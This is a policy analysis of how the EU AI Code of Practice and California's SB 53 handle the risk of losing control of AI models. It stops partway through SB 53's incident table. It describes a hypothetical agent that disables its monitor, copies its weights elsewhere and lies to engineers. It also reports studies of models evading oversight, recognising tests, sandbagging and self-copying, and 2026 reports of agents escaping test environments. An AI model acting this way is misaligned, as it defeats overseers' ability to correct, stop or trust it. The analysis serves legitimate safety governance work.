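# Loss-of-control risk in AI laws that rely on developers' own safety frameworks

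## What loss of control is, and why the law asks developers to judge it

Loss of control means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry early in the history of computing, but it is new to law. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (which developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act), California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all name it as a risk that the largest AI developers must address. All three leave most of the method to the developer, who decides what to measure, how to measure it and how much risk is acceptable. Whether such a duty makes developers answerable or hands the judgment back to them depends a good deal on what kind of risk this is and how well anyone can measure it.

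The fullest current expert description of loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The report uses the term only for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

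Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, run experiments on rented cloud computers. The agent can execute code and start new machines. It has been told to raise a certain score, but a monitoring program keeps halting its jobs. The agent switches off the monitor, copies its code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to servers on another account, and tells the engineers that everything is fine. Two weeks later, the engineers notice and close the original account, but the copies keep running on an unknown number of machines elsewhere.

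None of these steps requires the model to be conscious, and most have a counterpart in the laboratory. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI models could not complete the whole chain, because the models lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to open new cloud accounts. In July, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agreed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, but pointed to agents that already earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own running.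 Experts still disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

They also disagree about what counts as loss of control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) looked for a common definition and found none. The EU Code, for instance, does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report comes close to requiring that it be. The paper proposes sorting events by severity and persistence. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The runaway experiment above could be either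 of the first two, depending on what the copies do and how fast the engineers find them.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's narrow definition because it keeps emergency planning focused on catastrophes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports a wider definition, arguing that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Under a narrow definition, a developer can treat the runaway experiment as an ordinary malfunction until it is very bad. A wide definition creates a problem that Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf", in which reports of minor faults pile up and people stop taking the risk seriously.

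### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do when pushed to, and its propensities are what it tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its overseers or resisting correction. Bengio and colleagues hold that a loss of control requires both, along with a deployment environment that gives the model the opportunity. A customer service chatbot and an agent with cloud access may run on the same model, but only the agent can start new machines or send the model's weights elsewhere.

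The propensity that matters most here is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. It can arise without anyone wanting it. In one experiment in the same review, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers, because the feedback was an imperfect measure of the real goal. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was still skilled at the game but had learned the wrong goal, and researchers could not have detected this from its training record.

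Testers measure capabilities and propensities differently. To test a capability, they tell the model to perform a task, give it tools, and sometimes use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. One success proves that the model has the capability. To test a propensity, they put the model in a situation where it could gain by misbehaving, and count how often it does so without being told to. A low count is hard to interpret because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model might do.

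### Why weapons misuse is easier to assess

By comparison, it is fairly clear what tests should measure when a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The assessor can describe the attacker, for example as a novice with a certain education and budget. Researchers can run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. They can also compare the model with human experts, such as the PhD-level virologists whom frontier models have outscored on laboratory protocols. Some defences, such as controls on reagents and screening of DNA orders, do not depend on the model at all. The assessment is still difficult, and several developers concede that their tests no longer rule out serious biological or cyber risk.

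Loss-of-control concerns are usually about misalignment, where the hazard lies in the model rather than in an outside attacker. Someone could also instruct a model to escape its overseers, out of malice or out of sympathy for it. For misalignment, the assessor has to work out which goals, if any, training has produced, and a list of known adversaries would not reveal them.

There is also no record of past failures from which to estimate the risk. Mature safety-critical industries often hold their systems to a reliability figure, but nobody has observed a loss of control in the severe sense, and Casper and colleagues call its assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Clean test runs, in which the model doesn't misbehave, can't make up for the missing record. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a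 row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 10,000 clean runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 incidents a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. This calculation holds only if the test runs resemble real use.

The result also depends on how well oversight works. A model with the same propensities may be harmless if a monitor catches its attempts to undermine control but dangerous if the monitor misses them, so a figure for the model alone isn't enough to judge the risk. Oversight is also hard to assess. Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and Casper and colleagues warn that staff may struggle to verify this oversight. One popular kind of monitor reads the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers. This works well until training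 rewards reasoning that looks harmless, which can make the text misleading.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to work by Needham and colleagues in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that an alignment test simulates real use closely enough for behaviour in the test to predict behaviour outside it. If a model recognises the simulation and acts on that, the test no longer predicts how the model will behave in real use. To look for evaluation awareness, the institute counts how often models mention a test without prompting, and it also prompts them to tell test material from records of real use. More realistic simulations should help, but only to a point, because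 many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model could therefore reasonably assume that any such task is a test.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the difficulty formally. Let *E* be a set of tests and *Z(E)* any information that correlates with it, such as the structure of the prompts or the lack of the noise found in ordinary use. Suppose one model follows its developer's intentions everywhere and another follows them only when *Z(E)* indicates a test. The two behave alike within *E*, so no finite number of tests in *E* can tell them apart. This holds whether the second model has merely overfitted to the quirks of tests or switches objectives between contexts.

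This argument applies to tests of behaviour, and researchers might be able to look inside the model instead. That approach has had some early success. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 result in which Hua and colleagues weakened test-aware behaviour by altering a model's internal activations. But techniques for explaining models from the inside are still unreliable, and the evaluator Apollo Research has already concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

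There is not yet an accepted method for establishing that a frontier model is not misaligned. Bengio and colleagues call alignment "an open scientific problem" and find that nobody can give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The Singapore Consensus, published five months later, describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". One hope is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers and developers have started to write safety cases about alignment, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes this work as nascent and finds core problems in it by the standards of safety assurance, the field with the longest experience of such arguments. None of this shows that any particular model is misaligned, but it does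 mean that developers who declare a model safe in this respect, and critics who declare it unsafe, are judging on partial evidence.

### Safety frameworks, from promise to law

Developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It usually centers on if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, which is a level of danger the developer has defined, the developer must add safeguards and, under some frameworks, halt development.

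At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, committed to the practice by signing the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published. Others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (2024), commits each company to setting the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explaining how it chose them. Each company also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds the company has set.

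At the same summit, 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds could have replaced the ones each company sets for itself. The frameworks that followed still used the companies' own thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one.

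Developers' safety frameworks began to enter law in 2025, with the EU Code and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. There are fair reasons for building on what developers already did. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. An outsider would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a comparable model to check their work. Capabilities also change from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Loss of control adds a further reason, because there is no approved test of misalignment that a legislature could write into a statute.

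The developer lacks such a test too. It also has an interest in the answer, because delaying a release for more testing can reduce its market share, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Under Amazon's framework, for example, the company's senior leadership reviews the plan for reducing a critical risk, including how Amazon gains assurance that the plan works, and then approves the measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 0% for evidence that its assurance processes, such as alignment training, are sufficient.

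### Five questions, and two ways to be answerable

Any arrangement for judging this risk has to settle five matters, in its text or by default. The Seoul commitments settle them like this:

1. **Who defines the risk?** The company. The text speaks of "severe risks" and never mentions loss of control.
2. **Who sets the acceptable level?** The company, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government.
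3. **Who measures?** The company, which should consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate".
4. **Who checks?** Possibly nobody. The company has to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part.
5. **What follows if the judgment is wrong?** The text provides no penalty and no regulator.

A law can change any of these answers without changing the others, so the same five questions apply to each law and case that follows.

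The closing paragraph of the Seoul text also distinguishes whether a company's framework is adequate from whether the company follows it. Suppose a framework allows release only if a model fails to copy itself in at least 95 of 100 attempts. The model fails 97 times, and the company releases it. An official with the test records can confirm that the company followed its framework, but can't tell from them whether three successes in 100 is safe. The reverse also happens, when a company skips a test it promised and the model turns out to be harmless.

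A company that faces a penalty for breaking its own written promises has a reason to run the tests and keep the records, but also a reason to promise less. A duty to be safe is much heavier, and harder for a state to enforce. To enforce the promises, a state needs the framework, the records and the power to demand them. Enforcing safety also requires an official view of how much risk is too much and a way to measure that risk, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk of loss of control.

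## The EU Code of Practice: a rule to stop, with limits the developer sets

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to those models. The Act leaves the method largely open, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill the gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

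*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is one of the Code's three chapters. It sets out a procedure that ends with a rule to stop unless the developer has found the model's risks acceptable. Unlike the similar promise companies made at Seoul, this rule is backed by a law with fines, but the developer still decides what "acceptable" means.

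### What counts as loss of control

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter lists four risks that every company bound by it must assess, however unlikely the company thinks they are: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The wording is broad. The three verbs are joined by "or", so losing any one of these abilities is enough. If engineers can still switch a model off but can no longer correct its behaviour through training, they have lost control of it in the Code's sense. The word "reliably" widens the definition further, since a stop command that works nine times out of ten is not reliable. The loss does not have to be permanent either, since Samwald and colleagues treat difficulty of reversal as contributing to a systemic risk, not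 as essential to one. The word "systemic" narrows the definition. The risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One agent ignoring one stop command in a laboratory would not meet these conditions, though it would be evidence about a risk that might meet them.

Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the appendices sort the possible sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and the model's surroundings. The capabilities include evading human oversight, self-replication and knowing when a test is under way. The propensities in Appendix 1.3.2 include misalignment with human intent, "harmful resistance to goal modification", power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same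 position would have. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so an assessor doesn't have to settle whether a model intends anything. It gives the example of a model that detects a test and underperforms. The list of propensities is only a checklist for identifying risks and does not oblige a developer to set a limit on any of them.

### From scenario to decision

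A developer that signs the Code runs lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points it chooses, and must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The runaway experiment described earlier, in which an agent disables its monitor and copies itself to other servers, can show how a full assessment would go.

The company first writes up the experiment as a scenario (Measure 2.2 of the Code). It decides how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be. It then gathers evidence from outside the model, such as research literature, incident databases and expert interviews (Measure 3.1), and from tests of the model itself (Measure 3.2). The company might order the agent to copy its weights out of a sealed environment, to see whether it can. It might also give the agent an ordinary task with a monitor that gets in the way, to see whether the agent interferes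 with the monitor unprompted. The tests must be at least state-of-the-art and include open-ended exploration to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

The company then models the risk by tracing the steps by which the harm could happen (Measure 3.3), and estimates the harm's probability and severity (Measure 3.4). Suppose the company thinks that the agent will try to switch off its monitor in 1 run out of 10,000, that staff will miss 1 attempt in 100, and that 1 in 10 of the missed attempts will end with a working copy outside. Multiplying the three gives one escape in 10 million runs, or one every ten days on average at a million runs a day.

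The company may submit those figures, or it may submit "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", which Samwald and colleagues give as an example of an estimate. An official could challenge the 1 in 100 by asking how often staff had missed attempts in drills, but would find very little to challenge in "unlikely". Still, allowing words has some merit, because most of the inputs to a loss-of-control estimate are currently guesses, and multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements.

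The company then compares its findings with its own acceptance criteria, adding a safety margin for what the tests may have missed and for safeguards that could fail (Measure 4.1). If it finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. If it does not, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment (Measure 4.2).

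This rule is broader than a ban on unsafe releases because it also covers further development and the company's own use of the model. This matters especially for loss of control, since a model could escape from the laboratory building it long before any customer has access.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The developer must define risk tiers, the Code's name for thresholds, for each of the four named risks. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The tiers "may additionally incorporate" the model's propensities. A company could therefore define its top tier for loss of control as the ability to do a month of AI research without help, place its new model below that tier, and not include how often the model deceives its overseers in any tier.

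There is a good argument for basing the tiers on capabilities, because a model that cannot copy itself or keep track of a long plan is unlikely to escape, whatever its tendencies. Capabilities are also easier to test for than tendencies. But the argument weakens as models improve, because once a model has the relevant abilities, the case for running it has to rest on its tendencies and the safeguards around it. The developer must describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require, but not how much deception or resistance to correction would be too much.

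Even the duty to test for these tendencies is loose. Evaluations must cover "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" leaves room for a developer to skip one of them, such as propensities. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, could reply that the Code also requires an assessment to be "appropriate", and that an assessment of this risk without any propensity tests is not.

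In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. The drafting chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, so a small group of competitors could decide what best practice is. An "appropriate" measure may rest on best practice. For evaluations, risk modelling and estimation, the chapter requires the higher standard of "state of the art", defined as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Academic researchers and government institutes help set that standard, so the companies don't fully control it. But no existing method can establish that a frontier model is not misaligned, so a developer can use the best methods available, comply in full and still not know whether its model is safe.

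Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum requirements for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and they must reproduce the tools and software the developer expects the model to work with. The first requirement makes sense for biological weapons, but most loss-of-control scenarios have no misuser to match. The second is more useful, since an agent that will have cloud access in use must also have it in the test. Neither covers an agent that obtains access nobody meant to give it. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

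### What the developer has to show

The developer's framework must justify how the tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable. For each model, the developer must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report with a detailed justification for going ahead, the safety margin it used, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). The last item is probably the most valuable, because the developer must state beforehand what would prove it wrong. A Model Report that did all this well would be close to a safety case.

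The Code also requires the developer's report to include all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The developer must describe how it uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also report changes that affect whether safeguards work, such as the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering) becoming harder for people to read.

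The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't need official approval before release, so an official who finds the justification weak will usually be objecting after people have started using the model.

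The chapter also covers evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its chains of thought and internal activations. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. The security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat and require sandboxes to reduce the risk that it copies out its own weights. These duties address the right problems, but no known technique reliably stops a capable model from recognising a test, so developers can only minimise the risk of deception as far as current techniques allow.

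Developers must also use qualified outside evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company (Appendix 3.5). They are exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer is also exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

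Without an exception like this, a shortage of qualified evaluators could block every release. But for loss of control, the shortage is likely to be worst where outside evaluation is most needed, and the developer decides how much weight to give the missing evaluation. Outside evaluators also can't supply an evaluation method that doesn't exist, as Apollo Research's inconclusive tests of Claude 4.6 showed.

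Even after release, a developer must update its Model Report if events materially undermine the justification for going ahead. Samwald and colleagues give the example of near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The near miss may involve a "similar model", which can be a competitor's. If one company publishes an account of a model that almost escaped, others with comparable models may have to reopen their own assessments. Developers must also provide updated reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

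### Deadlines for serious incidents

When harm does occur, the developer has to report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Measure 9.3 sets the time limits for the first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the developer becomes aware of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying-out of model weights | 5 |
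| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

The limits also apply to reasonable suspicion, so a developer cannot wait for proof. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The table has no row for loss of control, so an agent that resists shutdown for a day and damages nothing would not trigger any of these deadlines unless it had also broken into something or copied out its weights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. In the runaway experiment, the engineers noticed after two weeks, so a report 19 days after the escape would still be on time. A company that monitors its agents poorly will learn of incidents later and can lawfully report them later,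 though it would have to answer for the poor monitoring under other parts of the Code.

### What stands behind the Code

A company must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged the Code an adequate tool for showing compliance (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). Some 26 companies were among the first to sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and still had not done so by the end of July 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement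 Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026), so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Signing the Code makes a company's position easier but does not protect it from enforcement. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on monitoring adherence to the Code. The opening of the chapter states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A company could in principle follow every measure and still breach Article 55, for example because its tiers were plainly too lax. The Commission therefore has legal room to judge whether a framework is adequate, but its stated focus favours the easier question of whether the company followed the procedure.

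Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective steps and restrict a model's access to the market, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how providers must give the Commission's evaluators access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts to help, and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

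These powers establish who checks a developer's judgment and what happens if it is wrong, both of which the Seoul text left open. The Commission can run its own evaluations instead of relying on the developer's. It is less certain that it can do so for a dozen companies at once, because the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

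### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered model security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release, and another covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the security questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*.

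The legal weight of these letters is a little unclear. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, which are separate from those for models, a company does not have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading.

According to TVN24, Virkkunen said that the Commission's questions came with guidance on how companies should carry out external evaluation. The content may matter more than the form, because the Commission has started to say what counts as an adequate method, a decision the Code largely leaves to developers.

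The Commission then turned to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and to tests in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission.

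On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. She also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on developers' own reports, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

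Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission intended to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, it had not publicly announced any finding of a breach or any fine over these incidents.

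### Does the Act reach the laboratory?

The companies may have a strong defence. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Because the agents got out during tests, some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover what happened. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed in part, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg reported another possible argument, that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

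The dispute affects Measure 4.2, in which signatories promise to stop developing a model, not merely to withhold it, if they find its risks unacceptable. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to punish a company for breaking that promise before release, which is when a new model first becomes able to escape. The official's reading would cover some of these cases, because a company whose model escaped and did damage in Europe would face the Act. But the law would then apply only after control had failed. It would do little about a company that ran a dangerous model in a poorly secured laboratory if the model happened not to escape.

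Bloomberg's other argument would come closer to covering that company because, under it, the poor risk assessment is itself the fault, whatever the outcome. No court has ruled on any of these readings.

### The drafters' defence and the critics' reply

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter call it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and present the Code as one part of a larger regime that the Commission still had to build. They wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for a protected reporting channel for whistleblowers, a unit to follow frontier developments, and an AI safety unit of 100 people. On staffing, the Commission began enforcement well short of what the drafters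 thought necessary. An earlier count by Agence Europe put 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff on AI safety.

The best argument for the Code's open wording is that the science is still changing. If the drafters had fixed a particular test for loss of control in July 2025, developers might by now be passing it with models that detect that they are being tested. The meaning of "state of the art" changes as research advances, and the recitals encourage companies to improve on their current methods. This is a good reason to leave methods open, but a weaker reason to let developers set the acceptable level of risk, because that is a judgment about how much danger other people should bear, and AI companies have no special expertise in it.

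Critics have mostly focused on whether anyone checks that providers comply. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results, and to go as far as fines and removal from the market where necessary.

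Verification would address a false or careless Model Report, but not a risk tier that the developer had set at the wrong level. To challenge the tier, the Commission would have to say how much risk of losing control of a model is too much, and neither the Code nor the Act gives a figure.

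## California's SB 53: publish a framework and keep to it

The duties in California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, concern events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The act sets these thresholds for how severe an event must be, but it doesn't limit how likely a developer may let such an event become.

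Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI (Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the company mostly decides what the framework contains.

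### The bill that came before

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A standard like "reasonable care" lets a court decide afterwards whether a developer did enough, regardless of what the developer wrote in its own documents.

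Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that the state needed safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, and Wiener used SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law.

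SB 53 became narrower before it passed. The final act leaves out the independent audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analysing the text as amended on 5 September, called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". In July the committee had called it only "narrower" and "light-touch".

In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature declares an intent "to create more transparency" and acknowledges that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". SB 1047 would have made such care a legal duty, but SB 53 mentions it only in the findings.

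### A model that evades control

The findings also name loss of control, beside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, among the catastrophic risks that advanced AI might pose. It enters the binding part of the act through the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the floor of 50 people or $1 billion. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

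- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

California's definition requires a model to evade control, while the EU Code's covers people losing the ability to control a model. If engineers can no longer correct a model through training, for instance, it isn't obvious that the model has evaded anyone. California's definition is wider in another respect, because it includes the words "or user". An agent that escapes the control of the customer running it meets the definition even if its developer could still switch it off. The act defines neither "evading" nor "control", so a developer has to interpret both when it writes its framework.

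An escaped agent that steals $2 billion in one theft exceeds the threshold, but twenty escapes that cost $100 million each do not, unless someone can show that they form a single incident. Falls in share prices don't count. The act also excludes harm from information that was already public in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

The definition covers risks, so a developer must address them in its framework even if nobody has been hurt. The act doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material", and the developer makes the first judgment. A developer might put the yearly chance of an escape that causes $2 billion in damage at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would be $2 million a year, which an accountant might call immaterial for a company of this size, though the people who would bear the loss might disagree.

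A high floor is defensible because it keeps ordinary software faults out of a law about disasters and avoids the flood of minor reports that Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf". The computing threshold is a cruder filter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that it would miss the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests indicated that attackers could hijack them far more easily than comparable American models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

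### Which incidents the state hears about

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act lists four kinds of incident:

| Incident | What makes it reportable |
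|---|---|
| Someone or something gains unauthorised access to model weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, presumably above the floor of 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
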